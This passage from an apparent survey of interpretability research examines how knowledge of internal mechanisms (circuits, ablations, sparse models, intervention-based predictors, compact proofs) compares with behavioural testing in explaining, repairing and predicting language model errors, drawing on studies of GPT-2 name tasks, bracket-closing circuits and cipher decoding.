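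Part of the changed signal came from the object word. The researchers ran the extended circuit on the original prompt but changed what the added heads retrieved from the object's position, as if the word there were "snack" instead of, in the example, "bone". They kept the attention weights the same. The circuit then chose the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When the researchers also held the inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared, so most of the object's influence passed through those heads.

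The researchers did not find out which property of the object matters. They also used only one replacement word, so it is unclear whether "snack" is unusually helpful or the original objects are unusually harmful. Other studies had found signs that objects matter. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for prompts on which the published circuit's probabilities differed most from the model's. Many of these prompts involved a "kiss" or a "necklace", and the two researchers suggested that such words activate components outside the circuit. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found that GPT-2 small failed on 93% of prompts about "the keys" and 7.5% of the rest, though they also counted answers that were not names as failures.

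A second route to the wrong name begins with five heads in the first layer. They change how the model represents the recipient, and therefore the keys that the name-copying heads use to find that name. In one prompt, this change made a name mover attend less to the recipient's name, Katie, and made a head that lowers the logits of names attend more to it. Both effects favoured the other name, Vanessa. Copying the changed keys into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. The first route's change reproduced 120, so either change was enough by itself on at least 18 prompts.

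### Misfires and interference

The elimination rule should fail on a prompt that repeats both names, because both then qualify for elimination. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding sentences such as "Mary had a good day" to prompts where Mary was the recipient. GPT-2 small's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. The error rate was 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned the subject instead, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found these failures without knowing the circuit.

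The error about the bone has a different cause. Only one name repeats, so the rule and the circuit that implements it both give the right answer. The model goes wrong because information that the rule doesn't need changes what the inhibition heads do. As the shortcut explanation supposes, some parts serve several purposes, but the failure comes from interference between computations. Someone who knew only how the model produces correct answers would have no reason to suspect that the object word contributes to the error.

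It remains unclear how common each kind of error is. The published circuit reproduced 32 errors, which may be misfires of the main mechanism. Another 56 did not appear even in the extended circuit, which restored only attention heads.

Correct answers alone also leave much unknown about how a model works. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, compared training runs of a language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run, transferring the output of a single head from another prompt was enough to change which name the model chose. Another run required five heads. The two models' accuracies were 99% and 97%. Errors can further test a proposed circuit, because two mechanisms that produce nearly all the same correct answers may fail on different prompts.

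### How much of the gap comes from ablation

Ablation can itself remove an error. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found that the published circuit did better than the full model on prompts that repeat both names, where the circuit was expected to do poorly. The right name led by 2.72 in the circuit and 2.12 in the model. When the recipient appeared three times, it led by 3.17 in the circuit and 1.23 in the model.

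The ablation caused this by cutting the paths from the recipient's repeated name to the heads that detect duplicates. Those heads could then detect only the subject's repetition, so the circuit always correctly ruled out the subject's name. Nainani and colleagues call this "a byproduct of the knockout procedure". Restoring 10 connections for the first kind of prompt and 20 for the second reduced the leads to 1.62 and 0.97, much closer to the model's.

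Here the main mechanism misfires in the full model, but the misfire does not appear in the ablated circuit. Low error agreement alone therefore does not show that an error comes from outside the main mechanism. The line between the main mechanism and the rest of the model is also unclear in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Two of the five first-layer heads that they restored at the recipient's name already belonged to the published circuit, which used them only at the second mention of the subject.

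Mean ablation also helps explain why the circuits lean towards the right name. The averages that replace an omitted head's output come from prompts with many different objects, so they erase most of what the head would have passed on about a bone. The circuit then answers roughly as the model would for a typical object, and that answer is usually correct. The gap is still real, because the object influences the full model's answer and the circuit omits that influence.

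Another problem is that ablation changes how the remaining components behave. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied counterweights, components that oppose a signal in proportion to its strength. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the name circuit behaved this way. Suppose a counterweight cancels 30% of a signal. Removing a component that adds 1 to the right name's lead then reduces the lead by only 0.7, because the 0.3 that the counterweight was subtracting also disappears. Standard ablations also remove different amounts of signal from different prompts. When a model makes an error, the right and wrong answers often score almost equally, so such shifts could change the answer, but Ahmad and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

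A circuit's apparent quality can depend greatly on the test method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested the published circuit by ablating individual connections instead of whole heads, and the share of the model's lead that the circuit typically recovered rose from below 100% to well above it. Even with one fixed method, results for the middle half of the prompts could be spread over 50 percentage points.

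On the name task, the kind of ablation probably affects the size of the gap more than whether there is one, since all four circuits showed a gap under all three kinds. With resample ablation, the published circuit matched far more errors but fewer correct answers. Some of the extra matches are probably chance, because values from an unrelated prompt can change the answer in either direction when the choice is close.

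### Repairing errors through sparse circuits

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, started from errors and looked for the parts of a model whose removal would correct them. They worked with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and considered only the feed-forward layers, where each unit was one row of a weight matrix. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect questions that the model gets wrong, and have Gemini 3.1 Pro correct its answers with as few changes as possible. Also collect questions that it gets right.
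2. Freeze the weights and train a switch for each unit. The training turns off units to make the corrected answers more likely while preserving the answers that were already right.
3. Refine the switches with reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each question, and training favours switch settings that make the better answers more likely.
4. Turn units back on where this does little harm to the results.
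5. Retrain only the weights of the units that are still off.

The final circuits contained about 1.4% to 1.5% of the units. The table shows accuracy before and after the full repair. The public tests are GSM8K for mathematics and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Model and subject | Questions collected for repair | Public test | Average of eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0% → 53.5% | 80% → 91% | 66.6% → 66.6% |
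| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 6.0% → 75.5% | 73% → 77% | 62.4% → 61.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 3.0% → 78.5% | 59% → 60% | 66.6% → 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 0% → 81.0% | 59% → 59% | 62.4% → 59.8% |

The results in the first column overstate how general the repair is, because they include the training questions. On the public medical test, almost none of the improvement remained. Qwen's 11-point gain on GSM8K is substantial, but most of it didn't require finding a circuit, since LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, reached 88% with the same data. For Llama, the main benefit of the repair was avoiding the damage from LoRA, which reduced its GSM8K accuracy to 50%. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the repair raised Qwen's accuracy from 75% to 78% and lowered Llama's from 48% to 47%.

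The side effects were mostly small but not negligible. Repairing Llama's mathematics lowered its accuracy on a multi-step arithmetic test from 73% to 68%, while LoRA lowered it to 38%. The medical repair made Llama worse on all eight other tests. After five successive repairs, each for a different kind of mathematical error, Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 had fallen from 48% to 42%.

Liu and colleagues also studied narrower errors, using 100 variants of a single type of problem at a time. Without retraining, turning off less than 1% of the units raised accuracy from 0–36% to 76–95%. In four of these cases, they started from random, equally large sets of units and trained the switches in the same way. Accuracy with those sets averaged at most 13.5%, so the choice of units matters.

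The circuits depended partly on wording. On rephrased problems, turning off the same units raised Llama's accuracy by an average of 46 percentage points, but Qwen's by only 15. For one type of problem, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 1% to 91% on the original wording, but only from 17% to 25% on the new wording. Repeating the search on the rephrased problems produced a circuit that reached 95%. If a single faulty computation had caused these errors, the first circuit should have worked better on the new wording.

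A successful repair is also weak evidence about the cause, as it was for repetition loops. The switches were trained to produce right answers, so they may work around the fault rather than show where it is. Liu and colleagues did not test whether their circuits reproduce the original wrong answers. They could do so by copying the units' values from a failed run into a successful one and checking whether the same mistake appears.

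## Predicting new failures from a known mechanism

Researchers who understand a mechanism should be able to predict which untested inputs will make it fail, as well as reproduce or repair errors that have already been found. Few studies have attempted such predictions. The clearest success involves small models that OpenAI designed to be easy to interpret.

### A circuit that estimates depth by averaging

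Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code. At every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model connects to only a few others, so the circuit for a simple task is about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary "dense" model that predicts text equally well.

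One of their tasks was to close a list. A flat list of numbers needs one closing bracket, while the last row of a nested list (a list of lists) needs two. The model chooses between them as follows:

1. Every opening bracket activates a detector.
2. An attention head in layer 2 attends about equally to all the text so far, so its output is the average of the detector over that text. The model uses this average as its estimate of nesting depth.
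3. A head in layer 4 uses the estimate as its query. If the estimate is low, a built-in "sink" absorbs the head's attention and the head adds nothing. If the estimate is high, the head promotes two closing brackets.

The average is a shortcut. The right answer depends on how many brackets are open, but the average also depends on how long the text is. The table shows what the model would do with four texts if the threshold in the third step were 0.15.

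| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of failure from the circuit, and both occurred. Unmatched opening brackets in a code comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. Making a nested list very long made the model close it with only one, and these errors closely followed the size of the averaged signal. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, whose circuits the researchers had not worked out. This suggests that the dense models also use an average, although a different mechanism could also fail on long lists.

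A tester could have thought to try long lists without knowing about the circuit, but knowing that only the proportion of opening brackets matters allows more specific predictions. Filler text before the list should lower accuracy as much as extra items inside it, and adding a few stray opening brackets should restore accuracy.

Li and colleagues cite a similar case, in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) inspected a model's attention patterns, proposed a specific way the model could fail, and confirmed it by constructing a "visual illusion".

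### Readable circuits that predict wrongly

A small, easily read circuit can still lead to wrong predictions. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, as Gao and colleagues had found, but some of the circuits did not behave like the models they came from.

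In one task, the model had to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person named. To search for circuits, Drori used only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. A model can answer those prompts correctly by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender, but only the first method works when both people have the same gender.

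The full model got 81% of the same-gender prompts right, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs found a circuit that did well enough on the original prompts. Many of those circuits got almost every same-gender prompt wrong. Someone who trusted one of them would have predicted a failure that the model doesn't have, and whether they made that prediction would have depended on the random seed.

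The search can also create a computation instead of finding one. Drori searched for circuits that predict "is" after male names and "when" after female names, a pattern that makes no sense in English. About 30 nodes (neurons and similar small units) were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. Deleting the right parts of a network can evidently make the rest do something the whole network never did.

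Drori replaced the deleted parts with zeros, but thinks that averages, which Gao and colleagues used, might have given more faithful circuits. The bracket predictions are also less open to this criticism because Gao and colleagues confirmed the failure on long lists in the complete model. A prediction from a circuit needs to be tested in the complete model before anyone relies on it.

### The cost of reading a circuit

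Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits that looked simplest from a set of 20 tasks and interpreted them by hand, spending about a researcher-day on each. Their simplified account of the bracket circuit still left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, and the researchers don't expect them ever to be as efficient. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in 2026.

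One way around these limits is to train a sparse model to imitate a dense one, with a "bridge" at each layer that translates between their internal vectors. Gao and colleagues changed a channel in the sparse model that records whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark, then used the bridge to make the matching change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. They have not yet used this method to predict errors in a dense model.

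Researchers can also automate the reading. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write small programs that describe when a single weight matters by picking out positions in a text. To test a program, they deleted the weight everywhere and then restored it only at the positions the program picked out. For the program to count as good, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight only at the other positions could recover at most 25%.

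On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from the model by Gao and colleagues reliably passed this test, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M, a small dense model. These descriptions can be used to predict where deleting a weight will do damage on unseen text. Predicting where the intact model will go wrong would require combining many of them.

### Checking one intermediate result

In larger models, researchers seldom know a whole circuit, but they may know where the model stores one important intermediate result. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used such results to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They chose five tasks:

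- choosing the name that a sentence doesn't repeat, a version of the name-copying task
- deciding whether a price lies between two limits
- naming the country that a city is in
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects
- following an instruction to reveal nothing about the Harry Potter books

In the name task, the intermediate result is a position: whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers located it by intervention:

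1. They took pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, such as one whose answer was the first name and one whose answer was the second.
2. They copied part of the residual stream from the second prompt's run into the first prompt's run.
3. They trained the choice of which part to copy, so that the first prompt's answer switched to its second name and everything else stayed the same.

The first of their two prediction methods, counterfactual simulation, then tests a new prompt by transplanting its intermediate result:

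1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the stored position.
2. Paste this position into runs on several other prompts that the model is known to get right.
3. Measure how often those runs now give the name in the pasted position. A high share predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

For example, suppose the new prompt's answer is its second name, and one of the other prompts mentions Anna and Ben and has the answer Anna. After the transplant, the model should answer Ben. If the answer changes as expected in 15 of 16 such runs, the score is 0.94. If it does so in only nine, the score is 0.56, which suggests that the model did not compute the position correctly and that its answer to the new prompt is unreliable.

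In value probing, the second method, the researchers train a simple classifier to read "first" or "second" from the stored vector, using prompts that the model got right. The classifier's confidence on a new prompt is the score. A vector that lies between the two groups gets a low score, so the method predicts an error. Value probing needs no transplants, so it avoids the extra runs of the model.

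### Ten changes to the prompts

Huang, Tao and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of baseline: the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its output, and probes. The probes were classifiers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using internal vectors that the researchers chose without regard to the mechanism. They did not compare the methods with a test suite or with predictions based on the wording of the prompts.

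The researchers changed each task in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy, producing ten settings that differed from the prompts used for fitting. Each test contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table shows seven of the settings.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
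|---|---|---|---|
| Names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Cities, with the prompt in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities, with examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice with a misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, with longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, with a reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

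The researchers measured confidence in four ways, and the table gives the best of the four for each setting. This favors confidence in the comparison, because nobody would know in advance which measure to choose. In the last two settings, for example, the measure that scored 0.931 on longer passages scored only 0.491 on reworded requests.

Confidence predicted errors as well as counterfactual simulation did when the change was mild. In the city task, the prompt gives two worked examples before the question. When both examples came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 89%, and confidence scored 0.933 while counterfactual simulation scored 0.932. When both came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and confidence scored 0.739 while counterfactual simulation scored 0.931. The model was often confident in its wrong answers after this larger change, but its stored value for the country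 could still be used to identify them.

On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation had no advantage over confidence, scoring 0.785 against 0.810. According to the researchers, this is because these questions share only their multiple-choice format, so the known mechanism covers only how the model tracks the chosen option. A model can answer a question about international law incorrectly and still have a clear record of which option it chose.

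Value probing was less consistent. It scored higher than every measure of confidence on reworded name prompts (0.805 vs. 0.650), but lower than confidence on Chinese names (0.611 vs. 0.767).

The near-perfect score on Chinese names may be partly due to the task's simplicity. To know which name a transplant should produce, the researchers need the position of the new prompt's answer, which the paper lets them take from either the model's output or the prompt itself. In the name task, the prompt shows which name is repeated, so taking the position from the prompt amounts to using the right answer, whereas confidence scores are computed without it.

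The method predicts that an answer is wrong, but not which wrong answer the model will give. It also requires running the model on each prompt first, so researchers can't use it to describe a class of failing inputs in advance, as they could with the bracket circuit. But unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't need any examples of errors to learn from, which is useful for tasks where errors are rare.

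### An independent test on computer code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tests both methods on a different problem. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each program was correct. Their balanced accuracies were only 57% to 74%, so it would be useful to know which answers to trust.

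The intermediate result here was the model's own verdict, which the researchers located in six dimensions of its internal vector. They fitted each method on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on the others. The table shows how well each method separated right verdicts from wrong ones, again measured by AUC-ROC.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
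|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the results support Huang, Tao and colleagues. When the language changed, the ordinary probe lost most of its lead over confidence, while the two methods based on the mechanism kept most of theirs. For each pair of languages, the researchers compared value probing with the best method that didn't use the mechanism. Value probing's average lead was small (0.042) but statistically significant. For gpt-oss, neither mechanism-based method had a significant lead in the same comparison.

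Neither method transferred reliably between sets of programming problems. When fitted on LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and tested on BigCodeBench (practical tasks), both scored below 0.5 for Qwen3-Coder. In the opposite direction, they scored 0.680 and 0.695, close to the 0.669 for confidence.

Most of the advantage in new languages came from recognising problems on which the model was a bad judge. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder. A predictor that read only the problem's text might also recognise hard problems, but none of the study's six predictors was of this kind.

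### Whether the predictive part has to cause the answer

Huang, Tao and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour in new conditions. Campos and colleagues found some support for this. For Qwen3-Coder, the six dimensions chosen by intervention scored 0.70 to 0.75 in new languages, while random sets of six scored 0.48 to 0.61, so compressing the vector does not explain the improvement.

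But dimensions that control a model's answer don't always predict its errors. In the later layers of gpt-oss, transplanting the six dimensions produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, yet the same dimensions predicted errors no better than random ones. A plausible reason is that these layers hold the finished verdict. Copying a finished verdict changes the output whether the verdict is right or wrong, so a successful transplant is little evidence of how the model reached it. Similarly, Huang, Tao and colleagues found that some features in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly.

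A useful predictor can also be something that does not cause the behaviour. In the bracket models of Li and colleagues, attention patterns were good predictors even where the heads producing them worked against the predicted rule, and they provided information that the models' training settings did not.

The same researchers trained 79 small language models to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can bark will run", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and produces "Will the dog that can bark run?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Can the dog that bark will run?" The training text contained only sentences for which both rules gave the same result. The researchers measured an attention pattern that followed sentence structure on familiar sentences. This measurement again predicted which models would use the correct rule on new sentences.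 Ablating that attention did not change the models' choices.

A pattern that reliably accompanies a behaviour without causing it can be good enough for forecasts across many models trained in the same way. It gives less reason for confidence when the training changes, because no causal link ties the pattern to the behaviour. Even a causal link found on familiar data may not hold on unfamiliar data. In the bracket models, the effect of ablating a head on familiar strings was only weakly related to its effect on unfamiliar ones. Lee and colleagues give a similar example, in which researchers used chat text to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

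### Proofs of how often a model is right

In the earlier paper *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of a mechanism to prove, rather than forecast, that a model answers at least a certain share of all possible inputs correctly.

They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The trained models got 99.92% of sequences right on average. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to. In the sequence 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 therefore gets about 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention. The margin is narrow when several numbers are just below the largest.

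One way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ sequences (nearly 17 million). This gives an exact result but is impractical for any larger model. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, most of which use the mechanism to avoid checking every case. The table shows four of them.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it checks every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
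| The split into QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| The whole mechanism | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The whole mechanism, with simplified matrices for the QK circuit and direct path | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 28.3% |

The second proof relies on the fact that if one of these models is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on every sequence made from the same numbers. The shorter proofs group cases further and assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. The models are equally accurate in every row, so a lower figure means only that the proof has to allow for more possible errors.

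A proof is a strict test of an explanation because it has to allow for the most harmful values the unexplained parts could take. Ablation is more lenient because it replaces those parts with typical values. Among short proofs that used the same simplification of the QK circuit, the proven accuracy was higher for models whose weights fitted the simplification better.

That strictness is also the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. When the researchers simplified each matrix in the QK circuit separately, the error in each was small. But the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, so it guaranteed almost nothing. Real errors mostly cancel out, but there may be no short explanation of why. A model with dozens of layers would have far more of these errors.

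A proven accuracy bound of 95.31% means that at most 4.69% of sequences can fail, but it doesn't identify them. The weights are more useful for finding them, because the OV circuit reliably copies every number except those below about 7. Sequences made up only of these small numbers, about 0.01% of the total, are therefore a natural place to look for errors.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the same test to small networks trained on group operations, such as addition on a clock face. Its new explanation gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds than earlier explanations, and the comparison showed that the earlier ones had not fully accounted for the networks' behaviour.

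In all this work, researchers wrote the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main bottleneck for larger models. It explores building proofs from a crosscoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as a small number of active features. The paper analyzes an OV circuit but leaves the formal proof for future work.

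## What behavioural testing predicts without looking inside

Behavioural testing requires only prompts and replies, while reading a circuit or proving a bound requires a model's weights, which the companies behind the strongest models keep private. It also tests the whole system a user deals with, including hidden instructions, tools and the decoding rule, whereas a circuit usually describes only how the network performs one task.

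Behavioural tests also found most of the errors that researchers later traced to mechanisms. Users noticed repetition loops before anyone looked for repetition neurons, and Zhang and colleagues found GPT-2 small's wrong names from its outputs alone. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), research on such failures typically begins with simple, intuitive tests. In some cases, though, researchers looked inside the model first. They found "keep in bay" in a model's weights, and they predicted from attention heads that small models would overlook wrong numbers that match.

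Testers can forecast errors by sampling them with a test suite, working out what training rewards, or fitting a statistical predictor to past results.

### Sampling errors with a test suite

Testers can use a test suite, a set of questions with known answers, to estimate how often a model will fail on similar questions. They can learn more by changing one thing at a time. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a passage containing a red herring. The passage cut the share of correct answers from 62.2% to 49.1%. The share of answers whose written reasoning matched the reference solution fell from 57.9% to 45.9%.

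The models' answers stayed consistent across five repeats, so asking the same question several times would have given little warning. The experiment supports the prediction that irrelevant passages will cause errors on similar exams, but according to the paper, it doesn't identify the process that failed.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used a theory to choose their tests. Because training rewards next-word prediction, or autoregression, they predicted that models would do better when the task is common, when the right answer is probable text, and when the input is probable text. They expected this even on tasks such as reversing a list, where only one answer is right and probability should not matter.

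*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the formal version of this argument is Bayesian. As a simplified example, suppose that, by the model's estimate, a coded message fits the correct text 50 times as well as it fits a wrong one. If the wrong text is 10 times as common in ordinary writing, the correct text is still ahead by 5 to 1. If it is 200 times as common, the wrong text is ahead by 4 to 1, and the model gives the wrong answer.

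The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. The table shows this result and three others for GPT-4.

| Task | What differed | More probable case | Less probable case |
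|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a shift cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |

The theory can sometimes also suggest which wrong answer a model will give. When GPT-4 had to count 29 letters, it answered 30, a much more common number in text. But the theory could not have predicted GPT-4's wrong answer for an encoded message that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". GPT-4 decoded the message correctly when the cipher used a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, which is less than a hundredth as common online, it produced a sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

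These results are old, and so is the latest known direct retest. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the experiments on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy on the shift cipher rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

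The effect of task rarity had mostly disappeared. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, although it used far more reasoning for the rarer version. To check whether the tests had become too easy, the researchers had the model sort lists in which every word began with "i". It did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

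McCoy and colleagues suggested that a reasoning model may still favour probable text as it writes, or that it may prefer lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives some support to the second explanation. DeepSeek-R1 decoded a cipher correctly but often questioned its answer because the output "does not make sense in English", and QwQ-32B expressed similar doubts.

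A theory can also predict errors without identifying a cause that researchers can remove. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) averaged language models' logits over many prompts to measure which answers the models favoured regardless of context. In Qwen3 models, this baseline favoured the wrong answer in 75% to 85% of failures and correlated with how common each token is. But taking away the wrong answer's advantage does not give the right answer the support it lacks. Removing the direction associated with token frequency from the models' internal vectors corrected only about 1% of the failures, no more than a random change of the same size.

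### Rating questions by the abilities they demand

The training objective suggests which conditions will be hard, but it doesn't give a probability of success for each question. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, produced such probabilities with a statistical predictor. They first released the study as a preprint in 2025. Their method works as follows:

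1. GPT-4o rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it bundles together.
2. The researchers run a model on the questions and record which ones it gets right.
3. They train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict success from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.
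4. For a new question, they need only its ratings to make a prediction. They don't have to run the model on it.

A question about what Sally will believe after someone secretly moves her marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Ten simple sums in one question increase the amount of work but not the level of mathematics. To check the ratings, the researchers compared a sample of them with the consensus of five people. Average agreement was 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect.

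The ratings also help to explain failures. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half of the questions right. A distilled 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question is rated only 2 for quantitative and 1 for logical reasoning, while some questions in the hard part of OlymMATH, an Olympiad-level test, are rated 4 or 5. The model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard Olympiad questions.

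The researchers fitted predictors for 15 models, using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They compared the ratings with two predictors that use the question's text, one based on average word vectors and the other a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average AUC-ROC, weighted towards the more accurate models.

| Questions tested | Ability ratings | Word vectors | Fine-tuned Llama |
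|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model, but they did better when the questions changed. On new benchmarks, the word vectors did slightly worse than guessing. The difference is probably because word vectors capture the vocabulary of particular tests, whereas a rating of how much logical reasoning a question demands can mean the same thing on any test.

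The ratings lost more accuracy for reasoning models than for other models. The score fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. A predictor can't learn where a model's ability ends if the model passes nearly every test.

Other predictors use the model's written reasoning. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) divided 500 solutions from five open models into episodes such as reading, carrying out a step and checking. Checks near the beginning and end were associated with correct answers, while rereading the problem in the middle of a step was associated with wrong ones. Such a predictor has more information than one that uses only the question, but it can predict errors only after the model has started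 to answer.

### Rare inputs, new settings and hidden causes

Random tests often miss rare failures. If a model fails on one prompt in 100,000, a test of 10,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of including a failure. A 95% chance requires about 300,000 prompts. Yet a service that answers a billion prompts a day would fail on about 10,000 of them.

Huang, Tao and colleagues similarly argue that behavioural testing usually can't be comprehensive, because a language task allows so many combinations of words. Knowing the mechanism can narrow the search for errors. In the models Gross and colleagues trained, for example, a random test of 1,000 sequences would probably include none of the sequences of very small numbers that the OV circuit handles unreliably.

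A theory or a search method can also help testers narrow the search without looking inside the model. McCoy and colleagues targeted improbable answers directly instead of waiting for them to appear in a sample. Sun and colleagues traced false answers to a few trigger words almost entirely from inputs and outputs, but they had to start from a known error.

Test results can also change with the model's settings. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) included a letter-counting test of six recent models. The models answered correctly in 80.3% of runs with reasoning turned off and 99.3% with it set to high. On one item, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0 out of 100 to 100 out of 100. A tester who used only one setting would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other. Counting letters, once a standard example of failure, is no longer a hard test for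 these models when they reason.

Running more tests would help with that problem, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, a fixed benchmark can't represent everything people do with a general-purpose model. Their ratings extend results to new questions, and the fall to 0.75 shows how much information is lost when those questions come from an unfamiliar source.

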